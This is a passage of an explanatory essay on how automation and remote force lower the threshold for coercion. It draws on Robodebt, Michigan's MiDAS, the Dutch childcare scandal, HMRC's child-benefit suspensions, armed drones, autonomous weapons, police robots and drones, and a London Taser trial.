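The scheme was unlikely to deter much. A demand in 2016 could not change what someone had declared in 2011. It might have made people more careful in future, but people who declared everything correctly also received debts, which weakened the reward for honesty that Stigler described.

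In 2016 Robodebt was still a small part of the department's debt collection. The department sent debt notices to about 1.57 million people that year, and 126,571 of them (8%) received theirs through the online system.

### Refunds and settlements

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, and the Federal Court declared that such averages could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion in total. These sums include some money that people did owe, because the government cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. *Accountability and justice*, the 2022 report of a Senate inquiry, gives the number of people affected as 433,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives it as more than 500,000.

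The scheme also lost the government about A$565 million before later compensation. AAP News' *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that it saved A$406 million, against a planned A$4.7 billion, and cost A$971 million to run and wind back. The harm to recipients went beyond money. The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. Officials sometimes reviewed the individual case, but none of the deaths led to a review of the whole system.

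A first class action, settled in 2020, added A$112 million in compensation. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* found that 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50. That settlement did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million goes to about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

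AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government planned to make the payments before the end of 2026 and to exempt them from tax and benefit income tests. Parliament passed the law in September. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that financed the class action has appealed over the payout.

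### Was the software to blame?

Much of the harm came from decisions made by people rather than software. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might conflict with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. The cabinet paper the next month did not mention averaging and said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. In August 2018, a law firm's draft advice concluded that the department could not lawfully use averaging to determine benefits. Officials never had the advice finalized, and averaging continued for another 15 months.

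Some officials also deceived the people who were supposed to check their work. After an investigation that began in April 2025, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. One intentionally misled another department's officials while the cabinet paper was being prepared, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, and it did not refer the two for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

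The deception mattered because the Ombudsman's report was the best early chance to stop the scheme. Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department held, and did not question whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. In the model's terms, officials kept expected blame low by hiding what they could be blamed for.

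They were also under heavy pressure to save money. In a passage that Self Employed Australia reproduces, the royal commission found that senior staff measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved. The interim process strengthens this explanation, because staff were already using the same flawed method by hand in 2015. An agency under the same pressure, with the same disregard for legal advice, could have raised many false debts without automation.

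Officials' choices explain why the debts were unlawful and often false, but officials could hardly have raised hundreds of thousands of them without automation. The forecast savings depended on taking staff out of most cases, so the software also helps explain why ministers found such a large target believable.

Automation also removed some of the people who might have noticed the mistakes. A long-serving Centrelink worker complained in early 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. The software added the penalty automatically in many cases and generated most of the notices ordering banks and the tax office to hand over people's money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) points out that a person had intervened in every investigation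 under the earlier process.

The labour savings were smaller than expected because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. An institution sets its threshold for pursuing a case by what it expects the case to cost, and the department had started hundreds of thousands of cases before it learned the actual cost.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

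Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Centrelink because it accused people of fraud. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that compared workers' claims with employers' records. When they differed, the software sent the worker a questionnaire and could automatically issue a finding of fraud if the worker didn't answer. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. The state later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015. Of the 40,195 made by the software alone, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff.

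Human review may therefore have halved the error rate, though staff may have handled clearer cases. Almost half of the fraud findings were wrong even when staff were involved. The severity of the penalties, which legislators had set, and the agency's practice of treating silence as evidence of dishonesty were both human decisions. A court approved a $20 million settlement in 2024.

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, software had a smaller role. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications staff would examine, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials then applied the rule that ruined families. Under that rule, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 of the childcare costs might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until 2019.

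The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents had suffered, and later counts were much higher. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry. The scoring model had a discriminatory influence on whom staff investigated, but staff could have ruined the same families without it. The case is weak evidence that automation lowers the threshold for coercion, and better evidence that a harsh rule makes each selection error far more damaging.

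### Britain's travel records

In August 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began looking for parents who had moved abroad and kept claiming child benefit. A parent can lose the benefit after more than eight weeks out of the country. HMRC compared its records with Home Office travel data, and by the end of October it had suspended payments on 23,794 claims. Parents then had to fill in a form with 70 questions to prove that they still lived in Britain.

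The travel data included flights that people had booked but not taken. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family who never left because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other families had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the data showed them leaving but not returning.

HMRC could have caught many of these mistakes by checking whether the parent was still on a British payroll. It removed that check because it lacked experienced staff, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026), which reports the findings of the government's auditor. As in Australia, people decided to save labour by dropping the step that would have protected the innocent.

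The mistakes took months to emerge. An early HMRC letter, quoted in The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*, said that 3,673 of the claimants, or 15%, had proved eligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that the share had reached 59% by April 2026. The first results therefore understated the share of wrongful suspensions by about three-quarters.

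Unlike Robodebt, the British scheme found a good deal of real overpayment. About 9,600 of the families were ineligible. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC estimated the savings at £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had first assumed for the year. HMRC estimated its return at £14 for every £1 spent, whereas the Treasury and the Cabinet Office usually expect at least £3.

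Judging by that return, HMRC could have afforded to be more careful. If the return was calculated on the £60 million, the scheme cost about £4.3 million, or £180 per claim. HMRC could then have spent up to £840 per claim and still met the usual standard of a three-to-one return. A payroll check and a letter before the suspension would surely have cost far less than the extra £660. The £14 figure also leaves out parents' lost time and worry, and the strain on those who went without the money for weeks.

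### Matching that leaves room for doubt

Centrelink's earlier process shows that a welfare agency can match records on a large scale without treating every mismatch as a debt. Officers sometimes averaged incomes, but the royal commission found that this was fairly rare and usually done with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. The process left some real overpayments uncollected, and nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of its error rate. Its main safeguard was the cost to the department of each case, which made officers choose cases carefully.

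HMRC's pilot saved more per case than the national scheme. IBTimes UK's *HMRC Child Benefits Crackdown Backfires* reports that early trials flagged about 2,600 cases and prevented about £17 million in overpayments, or about £6,500 per case. The national scheme saved about £2,500 per case. The difference is consistent with the national scheme flagging many more eligible families, though HMRC may also have used its strongest cases in the trials.

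HMRC has since taken back part of the burden of proof. It promised to contact parents and give them a month to reply before it stops any payment, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. It also promised to shorten the form. A second rollout began in March 2026 under closer supervision, according to the National Audit Office. The travel records are still unreliable, and a parent who misses the letter could still lose the benefit, but a false match alone no longer stops payment.

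## Armed drones and risk to one's own forces

A government that sends soldiers or pilots to attack someone may lose them, a risk that a welfare office doesn't take when it sends out a debt notice. This risk is often the largest part of c, and armed drones almost remove it. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) point out in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that an enemy could shoot down every American drone without killing anyone, because the crews may be thousands of miles away.

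### The moral hazard argument

People with insurance may take less care because the insurer pays for some of the damage, a problem known as moral hazard. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps argue that drones affect governments in a similar way. Losing a drone kills no one on the attacker's side, so voters have less reason to oppose the attack and leaders expect less political trouble. Leaders will then strike for smaller gains, or with a poorer chance of success, than if they had to send people. Mistakes harm those who live near the target, who have no vote in the attacker's elections.

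In the model's terms, a drone lowers both the danger and the expected blame, and it may also save money. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, prices a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane at $17 million and a similarly capable Predator drone at just over $4 million, though drones also need many support staff. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, told a conference that drones could "lower the threshold" for lethal force, according to Drone Wars UK's *Drones do ‘lower threshold for use of lethal force’ academic study finds*.

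Defenders of drones reply that they mostly replace attacks that crewed aircraft, missiles or commandos would have made anyway. If so, drones add few strikes, and each strike may do less harm, because a drone can watch a target for hours, wait for bystanders to leave and then use a fairly small weapon. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* summarises the philosopher Bradley Strawser's stronger claim that an army able to attack by drone has a moral duty to do so rather than risk its soldiers.

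Both sides could be right about different strikes, depending on what the government would have done without the drone. Against an enemy with no air defences, a crewed aircraft is almost as safe as a drone, so the drone probably replaces it. If the only alternative was a raid on foot, commanders might have let the target go.

### What the public will support

The claim that voters mind drone strikes less is the easiest part of the argument to test. Walsh and Schulzke asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to imagine being the defense secretary and to choose five times between two proposed attacks. The weapon, the target, the aim, the chance of success, the risk to civilians and the views of other countries varied at random. Respondents chose attacks by ground troops less often than drone strikes. They chose crewed air strikes almost as often as drone strikes, and the small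 difference could be due to chance. A moderate or high risk of civilian deaths also reduced support.

Respondents, then, disliked sending troops into ground combat but hardly cared whether an aircraft had a pilot on board. Walsh and Schulzke link this to America's recent wars against enemies that could rarely shoot down a plane.

In another experiment, people read a news story about a planned attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Support was high for all three, and the gaps between them were modest. When Walsh and Schulzke varied the purpose of the attack, roughly 20 to 40% of respondents did not want even a drone strike. They conclude that drones could shift a closely divided public towards supporting war but would not let leaders use force however they liked.

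Walsh and Schulzke also tested moral hazard directly. They reasoned that if drones created a moral hazard, people would stop caring about the alternatives once a drone could do the job. A further 1,147 people read about an American attack to help Iraqi troops hold a bridge. Half learned that the alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, were likely to work, and half that they were unlikely to. People still cared about the alternatives when a drone was available. According to a calculation from the published results, learning that the alternatives were likely to work cut the odds of stronger support for the attack by 49% for drones, 37% for crewed aircraft and 55% for ground troops. The differences between the weapons could easily be due to chance.

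This is a weaker test of the threshold than it seems. A good alternative lowers v, the extra value of attacking, whatever the weapon, so even people whose c had fallen a lot would support the attack less. If drones lower the threshold, people should support drone attacks more than other attacks when everything else is equal. In that comparison, the experiments found modestly more support for using drones than for using ground troops, and almost no more than for using crewed aircraft.

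The surveys also measured voters' views, while the moral hazard argument is mainly about leaders. Walsh and Schulzke cite research suggesting that officials underestimate the public's tolerance of military deaths. If so, drones reduce the blame leaders expect by more than they change public opinion. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which presidents and national security officials, like the public, were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

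### Threats and escalation

A state can also coerce by threatening force, and drones may change how effective its threats are. Walsh and Schulzke draw on a common theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining. In a simple version, two states dispute something worth 1. The first would win it in a war with probability p, and fighting would leave the first state worse off by a and the second by b. The first state prefers peace if a settlement gives it more than p − a, and the second prefers peace if it has to give up less than p + b. The range of settlements that both prefer to war therefore has width a + b.

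If p is 0.6 and each cost is 0.2, that range runs from 0.4 to 0.8. If drones cut the first state's cost to 0.05, the range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.8, which leaves less room for a deal and makes war more likely. Even if the two sides reach a deal, the first state will no longer accept less than 0.55. Drones that hit their targets more reliably might also raise b, which would widen the range again and let the first state demand more.

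Political scientist Amy Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at two American defence colleges between 2015 and 2017, and found some support for the idea that cheap force makes threats more effective, according to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. Zegart argues that in a long conflict a cheap weapon can be more convincing, because the target knows that the attacker can afford to continue. Strategists have usually thought that expensive threats are more believable, since moving an army shows that a government is serious.

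If the target gives in, a state with drones can coerce more while striking less, and a count of strikes would miss the increase in coercion. But the survey recorded officers' opinions rather than what governments did, and Zegart wrote about advanced drones that were still in development. Zegart also expects other countries to find ways to counter them.

Drones may make a crisis less dangerous once it has begun. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, struck a Turkish supply convoy and announced sanctions. The fact that the drone had no pilot aboard may not explain the whole difference, since the jet was the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months.

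Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals planned a response to the loss of an American aircraft. Each game was randomly assigned an aircraft with or without a crew, and everything else stayed the same. The games, and a survey experiment with military officers, supported the idea that people retaliate less for the loss of a drone because they feel less anger and less need to weaken the enemy. The anger may be milder in a wargame than in a real crisis because nobody dies, but President Trump reasoned similarly after Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019. He said, "We had nobody in the drone", and added that a crew would have made a big difference.

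Lin-Greenberg (2019) argues in *Remote Controlled Restraint* that drones lead states to use force more often but make each confrontation less likely to grow into a wider war. The lower risk of escalation helps most when two states face each other, and does little for people living where a powerful state attacks militants who cannot strike back in kind.

### The American record

The United States first used an armed drone to kill an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen in 2002. According to *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), the Obama administration later authorised strikes outside declared war zones at ten times the Bush administration's rate, or about one every 5.4 days. It cites Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that American drones killed 10,000 to 17,000 people in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen between 2002 and 2020, including 800 to 1,750 civilians. Obama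 came to think that the machinery "started becoming too easy".

The record on captures fits the moral hazard argument. Officials said they would rather capture terrorists than kill them. Yet Kreps and Lushenko wrote for Good Authority in 2021 that US forces tried to capture high-profile terrorists only three times between 2011 and 2013, while carrying out 200 drone strikes that killed an estimated 1,000 people. A capture requires soldiers on the ground, so one would expect these figures if officials valued their soldiers' safety above their stated preference for capture.

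It is unclear what the United States would have done without drones. Some targets lived where a raid would have been very dangerous or would have outraged the local government. The United States might have bombed them from crewed aircraft or left them alone. Kreps and Lushenko concede that nobody can prove drones lower the threshold for conflict, and they call the evidence circumstantial and anecdotal.

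The years before armed drones offer a rough comparison. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan but did not keep up the attacks. The campaigns after 2001 lasted far longer, but the September 11 attacks had made killing al-Qaeda members seem much more valuable, so v rose at about the same time as c fell. In Yemen, American forces used cruise missiles, crewed aircraft and special forces alongside drones, which suggests that at least some drone strikes were substitutes for other kinds of attack.

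Comparing countries might separate the two causes, since more than 100 now have drones of some kind and they acquired them at different times. But a government that expects to fight is more likely to buy armed drones, and it might have gone to war without them. A convincing study would need something that affected who could buy drones without affecting who wanted to fight, such as a change in a supplier's export rules.

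### A stricter rule for the same machine

A government can also make its strikes harder to approve. Under President Bush, commanders needed only "reasonable certainty", a standard that allowed for some civilian deaths. In May 2013 Obama announced a stricter policy for places outside declared war zones. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. Officials also needed "near certainty" that they had identified the right person and that no civilians would die.

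Raman and colleagues studied how the new standard affected strikes in Pakistan. Officials told them that it had come into use well before the announcement, and the researchers date its start to July 2011. The table is based on their figures, which use the midpoint between low and high estimates of deaths.

| Period | Strikes | People killed | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
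| Before July 2011 | 263 | 2,256 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to the announcement in May 2013 | 106 | 680 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After the announcement | 61 | 334 | 7 | 0.1 |

They estimated the rule's effect by fitting one trend to the months before July 2011 and another to the months after, then measuring the jump between the two. They found about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month. The number of strikes did not change significantly at that point, although it was much lower in later years. The rule seems to have made officials choose strikes more carefully, but the evidence that it made them strike less often is weak.

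Even the estimate for civilian deaths is uncertain. In the most cautious version of the test, a jump this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the rule had no effect. With a longer span of data, the estimate was smaller and that probability was 14%. The team also chose July 2011 partly because the data showed a break there, which makes a jump easier to find. Militants may have changed their habits, and drone technology was improving, so either could explain part of the jump. The paper reports a total of 351 strikes in one place, but its monthly figures add up to 430. It also seems to leave out months without strikes, so it could miss longer pauses between attacks.

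Still, the fall in civilian deaths was large, and no new type of aircraft was introduced in July 2011 that could explain it. The rule worked by making each strike harder to approve. Intelligence officers had to identify a particular person instead of relying on behaviour that looked suspicious, and commanders paid more attention to estimates of civilian harm. In Robodebt, by contrast, the department saved money by no longer gathering the evidence itself.

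Such a rule lasts only as long as leaders want it to. The Trump administration later lowered the standard for civilian men to "reasonable certainty", while keeping "near certainty" for women and children. In August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, a US drone killed ten civilians in the city, including children. The general in charge first defended the strike by saying that his forces had no time to study the suspect's routine. Fear of another attack had made a quick strike seem more valuable and the usual checks seem too slow.

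Outside oversight can also make strikes easier to defend. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports a March 2021 survey in which Americans saw strikes as more legitimate if other countries appeared to help constrain them. Respondents could excuse civilian deaths if the strikes supported a battlefield operation. Oversight that reassures the public without making strikes more careful would therefore reduce the blame a government expects for a strike and make it more willing to order one.

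### When a lower threshold might be good

A lower threshold can also allow justified uses of force that would otherwise never happen because the expected losses are too high. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue that drones could make humanitarian intervention more likely and more effective. They think that fear of losing soldiers helped keep the Clinton administration out of Rwanda and made the later intervention in Kosovo less effective. In the model, a government's v may reflect little concern for foreign lives, so a rescue worth a great deal to the world can still fall below the threshold.

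Di Nucci, in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, accepts that some interventions would be good but asks whether they would outweigh the other violence that drones make easier. Comparing the number of just and unjust wars would not settle this, because many drone killings do not count as wars. Lower danger to soldiers also removes only one obstacle to intervening, since a drone can destroy a militia's vehicles but can't guard a refugee camp or hand out food.

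Di Nucci also doubts that saving soldiers is the main reason drones make force easier to use. In 2013 Obama defended drone strikes by warning that ground operations would make Americans look like an occupying army. Foreign governments may find drones easier to accept, journalists find the strikes harder to report on, and fewer legal procedures apply. All of these reduce the blame a government expects, and would do so even if no soldier's life were at stake. If avoiding blame is the main reason, governments could raise the threshold for using force without giving up drones, for example by disclosing each strike and the evidence for it.

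Drones may shift the danger to the attacker's own civilians, because enemies who can't reach its soldiers may turn to terrorism. Di Nucci offers no evidence that this has happened, but if it did, a government could find force easier to use while losing more of its people.

### Boat strikes and cheap drones in 2026

Since about September 2025, the US military has attacked boats that the government suspects of smuggling drugs. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) counts 227 deaths in the first year and quotes a critic who calls the strikes a sign of the administration's lawlessness. *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (CBS News, 2026) puts the total at 231 deaths in 69 strikes by late September. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) reports that the strikes had killed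 at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels by 1 December.

The usual way to stop a smuggling boat is to board it, search it and arrest the crew. A strike that replaces a boarding is far harsher, because it kills suspects whom a court might have acquitted. It also spares the attacker the danger of sending a boarding party. These totals do not separate drones from other weapons, but the distinction may matter little here, because people in a small boat can hardly threaten a crewed aircraft.

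The campaign began when it did because government policy changed, not because of new technology. The United States had already been using armed drones for more than twenty years, but it now treats suspected smugglers as "narcoterrorists" and military targets. The ability to strike from a distance made that policy much easier to carry out. The official aim is to reduce the flow of drugs, but the number of boats destroyed does not show whether smugglers have been deterred.

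The Pentagon wants many more drones. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that officials hope to have it operating by 1 October 2027. A new command needs a law from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

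Under the memo, the command's goal is "winning the cost exchange", which broadly means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. Hegseth has compared cheap, mass-produced drones to the longbows that helped a small English army defeat a larger French one at Agincourt in 1415. The Predator mainly reduced the danger to pilots, but cheap drones would also reduce the financial part of c. A commander with thousands of them has less reason to save them for important targets.

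### Weapons without an operator

If a crew can fly only one drone at a time, keeping 1,000 remotely controlled drones in the air takes 1,000 crews on every shift. Autonomous drones, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, would still need people to maintain them and plan their missions, but each extra attack could cost little more than the munition. The number of attacks would then depend mainly on how many targets the software found.

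Removing the operator also removes someone who might object at the last moment, although this check is weaker than it sounds. Raman and colleagues explain that drone operators watch a target for a long time and can influence whether a strike is judged to meet the required standard, but that they have less influence than analysts or intelligence officers. Operators object only to strikes that are plainly illegal, and usually after the strike.

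The people who approve strikes matter more. The near-certainty rule depended on analysts, lawyers and senior officials who examined each case. A government with autonomous weapons could keep these checks, but the speed of human review would then limit the number of attacks. Or it could approve a type of target in advance and let the weapon match people or vehicles to the description. A mistake in that description could then affect every attack, like the demerit-point error in Queensland's camera system, but deaths, unlike demerit points, can't be reversed.

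Autonomy might also weaken the restraint that Lin-Greenberg found. Losing an autonomous weapon still kills nobody on the side that sent it, so leaders have the same reason for restraint. But Russia could ignore the loss of its drone in 2015 because people decided how to respond. A weapon that automatically returns fire leaves no time for that decision, and the other side may not know whether anyone ordered the attack.

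In November 2026, governments at the United Nations decided to draft rules on autonomous weapons. How much such rules affect the threshold for using force will depend on what they require of people. If an officer only has to press a button for each target the software suggests, approval takes a few seconds and will seldom stop an attack. Requiring the officer to examine the evidence for each target would mean that every attack still takes time and effort, which gives a commander some reason not to order it.

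## Police robots, drones and stun guns

A police officer who follows an armed suspect into a building may have to shoot to stay alive, and sending in a robot removes that need. Military drones also keep their crews out of danger, but air forces rarely attack to protect the crew, while police officers often use force to protect themselves. A police robot therefore removes a reason for using force as well as a risk of using it. In the model, this lowers both v and c, so police could use force either less or more.

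### Why force might fall or rise

The Policing Project, a group at New York University that drafts rules for police, describes two predictions about armed robots. Some people think the robots could let officers stay at a safe distance and use a stun weapon or an irritant where they would now fire a gun. Opponents expect more force overall, partly because officers may find it easier to hurt someone on a screen than someone in front of them. Laboratory experiments on moral distance have tested this idea.

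Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, model how an officer chooses between talking, a low level of force such as grabbing the suspect, and a gun. The officer weighs the time each option takes, the risk of injury to either person and the risk of discipline, and uses more force the more the suspect resists. A weapon between bare hands and a gun, such as a Taser, may replace some uses of a gun, because it is less likely to kill and to lead to discipline. It may also replace some grabbing, because the officer can keep away from the suspect. But talking can take a long time, so officers may also use the weapon on people whom they would otherwise have persuaded. Police researchers call this "lazy cop syndrome".

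Both predictions can be right. Suppose that in 1,000 tense encounters, officers shoot in 10, use lesser force in 190 and settle 800 by talking. They then get a new weapon, which they use in five encounters where they would have shot and in 40 that they would have settled by talking. Cases of force rise from 200 to 240 while shootings fall by half. Whether this is an improvement depends on how badly the new weapon hurts people.

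### What police have done with robots

In July 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed a gunman who had shot dead five officers. Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari report in *Regulating Police Robots* that negotiations had broken down. According to the Policing Project, no American police force has killed anyone with a robot since. Chicago's police alone reported 733 incidents involving firearms between 2005 and 2015, so killing by robot is extremely rare by comparison. The Dallas case is also weak evidence on whether robots make police quicker to use force, because police would probably have used deadly force against this man anyway. The robot spared them an assault in which more officers might have died.

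Robots that carry weaker weapons could matter more, because police would have many more occasions to use them. Isaacs and colleagues report that police outside the United States have used robots equipped with tear gas, pepper spray and paintballs. In 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, announced a Taser-carrying drone as a response to mass shootings. It paused the work but has not abandoned the idea. Axon has since bought a company that sells a drone accessory that can fire five bursts of sound at 165 decibels, louder than a handgun.

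Public opposition has held back some of these plans. In 2022 San Francisco approved a policy that would have let police use robots for deadly force, then reversed it after a backlash. Oakland's police dropped a similar proposal that year. In both cities, the prospect of blame stopped the plan before anyone had used an armed robot. EFF, a digital rights group, thinks San Francisco's ban on deadly robots is too narrow. It wants cities to ban the use of robots and drones to hurt people at all, including with Tasers and rubber bullets.

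New York's police restrict their robots more than a ban on killing would. NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), a policy dated 4 February, covers three machines, including the four-legged "Digidog", that officers send into hostage situations and other emergencies. The robots carry no weapons, and officers may not use them for patrol, traffic enforcement or crowd control, or to immobilise a suspect. When officers request a robot from a specialist unit, a supervisor in that unit decides whether to use it, and an operator at the scene controls it throughout. The department wrote these limits itself and could change them, although a city law requires it to publish any new use. It logs the time, place and purpose of each deployment but keeps no video, so a researcher could count the deployments but not check what happened during them.

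Some police have begun to use unarmed drones in arrests. In June 2026 the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, used a drone with a magnet to pull a knife from a man's hand before deputies arrested him. Police1 reports that the office called this the first known use of a drone to disarm a suspect. The man also had a firearm and had not responded to negotiators, but Ars Technica's *Police tout using drone to disarm incapacitated person in “nationwide first”* (2026) notes that he was motionless at the time. In Denver, a drone searching a house blew a curtain aside and revealed a man. Police said he surrendered when he saw the drone.

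In both cases the drone seems to have been a milder substitute for a dangerous approach by officers. But police chose to publicise these cases, and they are less likely to publicise a flight that went badly.

### Drones sent to emergency calls

Far more police drones carry only a camera. Under a "drone as first responder" programme, the police send a drone to an emergency call, often before an officer can get there. Chula Vista, California, started the first such programme in 2018. About 1,500 American police agencies now have drones, according to DroneXL (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) granted 976 waivers for first-responder drones between 2018 and April 2025, EFF reports. It then simplified the process and issued more than 950 waivers to police, fire and rescue agencies in eight months, according to its *Drone Debrief*.

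Drone video can prevent police from using force by correcting a caller's mistake. In Fairfax County, Virginia, a caller reported a man with a bow and arrow. A drone arrived in 57 seconds and showed a man in a mental health crisis pointing a stick at passing cars, so police downgraded their response, according to WTOP's *‘2026 difference maker’* (2026). Government Technology describes a similar case in Chula Vista, in which the reported gun was a cigarette lighter. Officers who believed the callers might have arrived ready to shoot. In the model, the caller's mistake raises v, and the drone video lowers it again.

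Drones can also lead to more force by helping police find more people to arrest. Maftah (2026), in *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*, reports that San Francisco flew 78% of its drone missions for property crimes. Ba and Grogger cite a survey showing that police use some force in roughly a fifth of arrests, so if these flights lead to extra arrests, some of them will involve force. A department could then use more force in total even if each arrest became calmer.

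Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, completed a randomised trial of police programmes that use drones as first responders. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes it as the world's first. The trial ran in Montgomery County, Maryland, from December 2025 to April 2026 and included 652 drone deployments. Drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, and patrols 12.3 minutes. In 19.5% of deployments, about 127 calls, the pilot decided that no officer needed to go.

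Officers cannot use force at calls they never reach, so those 127 calls are the best reason so far to expect drones to reduce the use of force. But the published results cover response times, not force, and 652 deployments are probably too few to detect a reduction. If officers used force in 1% of such calls, there would be about six or seven cases without drones. If drones halved that number, the difference of about three cases could easily be due to chance.

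Another study by Mourtgos and colleagues, of a large urban police department, does examine whether drones affect the use of force. They expected to publish it in summer 2026, but no published version seems to have appeared by early December. Other trials won't answer this question soon. In *Trial Phoenix*, Coles (2026) registered a San Francisco police trial in which pilots flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone to a low-priority call. It measures how long calls take, how they end and whether officers are safer, but has no separate measure of force. Calgary Police Service (2026) began a 90-day trial with two drones in September and has yet to report results.

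No published study settles whether robots or drones make police use more or less force. Maftah reviewed a proposal by Berkeley's police and concluded that neither research nor other cities' experience supported claims that drones calm encounters. In another version of that review, the UC Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center rates the evidence on force as "anecdotal only".

The Policing Project wants a moratorium on all use of force by police robots until researchers know more, because oversight of American police is weak and the law often shields police from liability. Under a moratorium, though, researchers couldn't study armed robots in ordinary police work and would have to rely on laboratory studies or evidence from other countries or similar weapons.

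### The London stun gun trial

Stun guns are the most robot-like police technology for which there is good causal evidence. A Taser fires two darts on wires up to 30 feet long and disables the target with an electric shock. The officer is present, chooses the target and pulls the trigger, so using a Taser is not delegation to a machine. But like a robot, it lets an officer overpower someone without getting within reach, which lowers the part of c that comes from danger.

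Between June 2016 and June 2017, researchers from Cambridge and the City of London Police, the small force that covers London's financial district, randomly chose 400 frontline shifts on which an officer would carry a Taser. They compared these with 400 shifts without one. Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) report in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* that officers with Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on the shifts without one. Their colleagues without Tasers used it 19% more often, and the increase across the whole force was 23%.

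Hardly any of this force came from the Taser itself. In almost 6,000 incidents, officers drew it nine times and fired it twice, according to the University of Cambridge. Most of the extra force must have been of other kinds, such as restraint, handcuffs and incapacitating spray. If all officers would otherwise have used force at the same rate, the three percentages imply that only about one in seven officers on the Taser shifts carried one, and that those without one accounted for roughly 70% of the extra force.

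The researchers think the sight of the Taser made suspects more aggressive, which psychologists call the "weapons effect", and that officers responded with more force. Suspects assaulted officers six times on Taser shifts and three times on the others. The researchers regard this doubling as significant, but it is weak evidence, because chance alone would split nine assaults at least this unevenly between two equal sets of shifts about half the time. Benjamin (2020), a social psychologist, also calculated in the blog post *Less than lethal weapons effect* that the effect on assaults was small, and questioned whether it mattered in practice.

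The Police Federation of England and Wales makes the same point about the assaults in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. The federation represents officers and wants Tasers for all who ask and qualify. It also objects that the City force is small and unusual, and that controllers send officers with Tasers to more dangerous calls, where they would use more force anyway.

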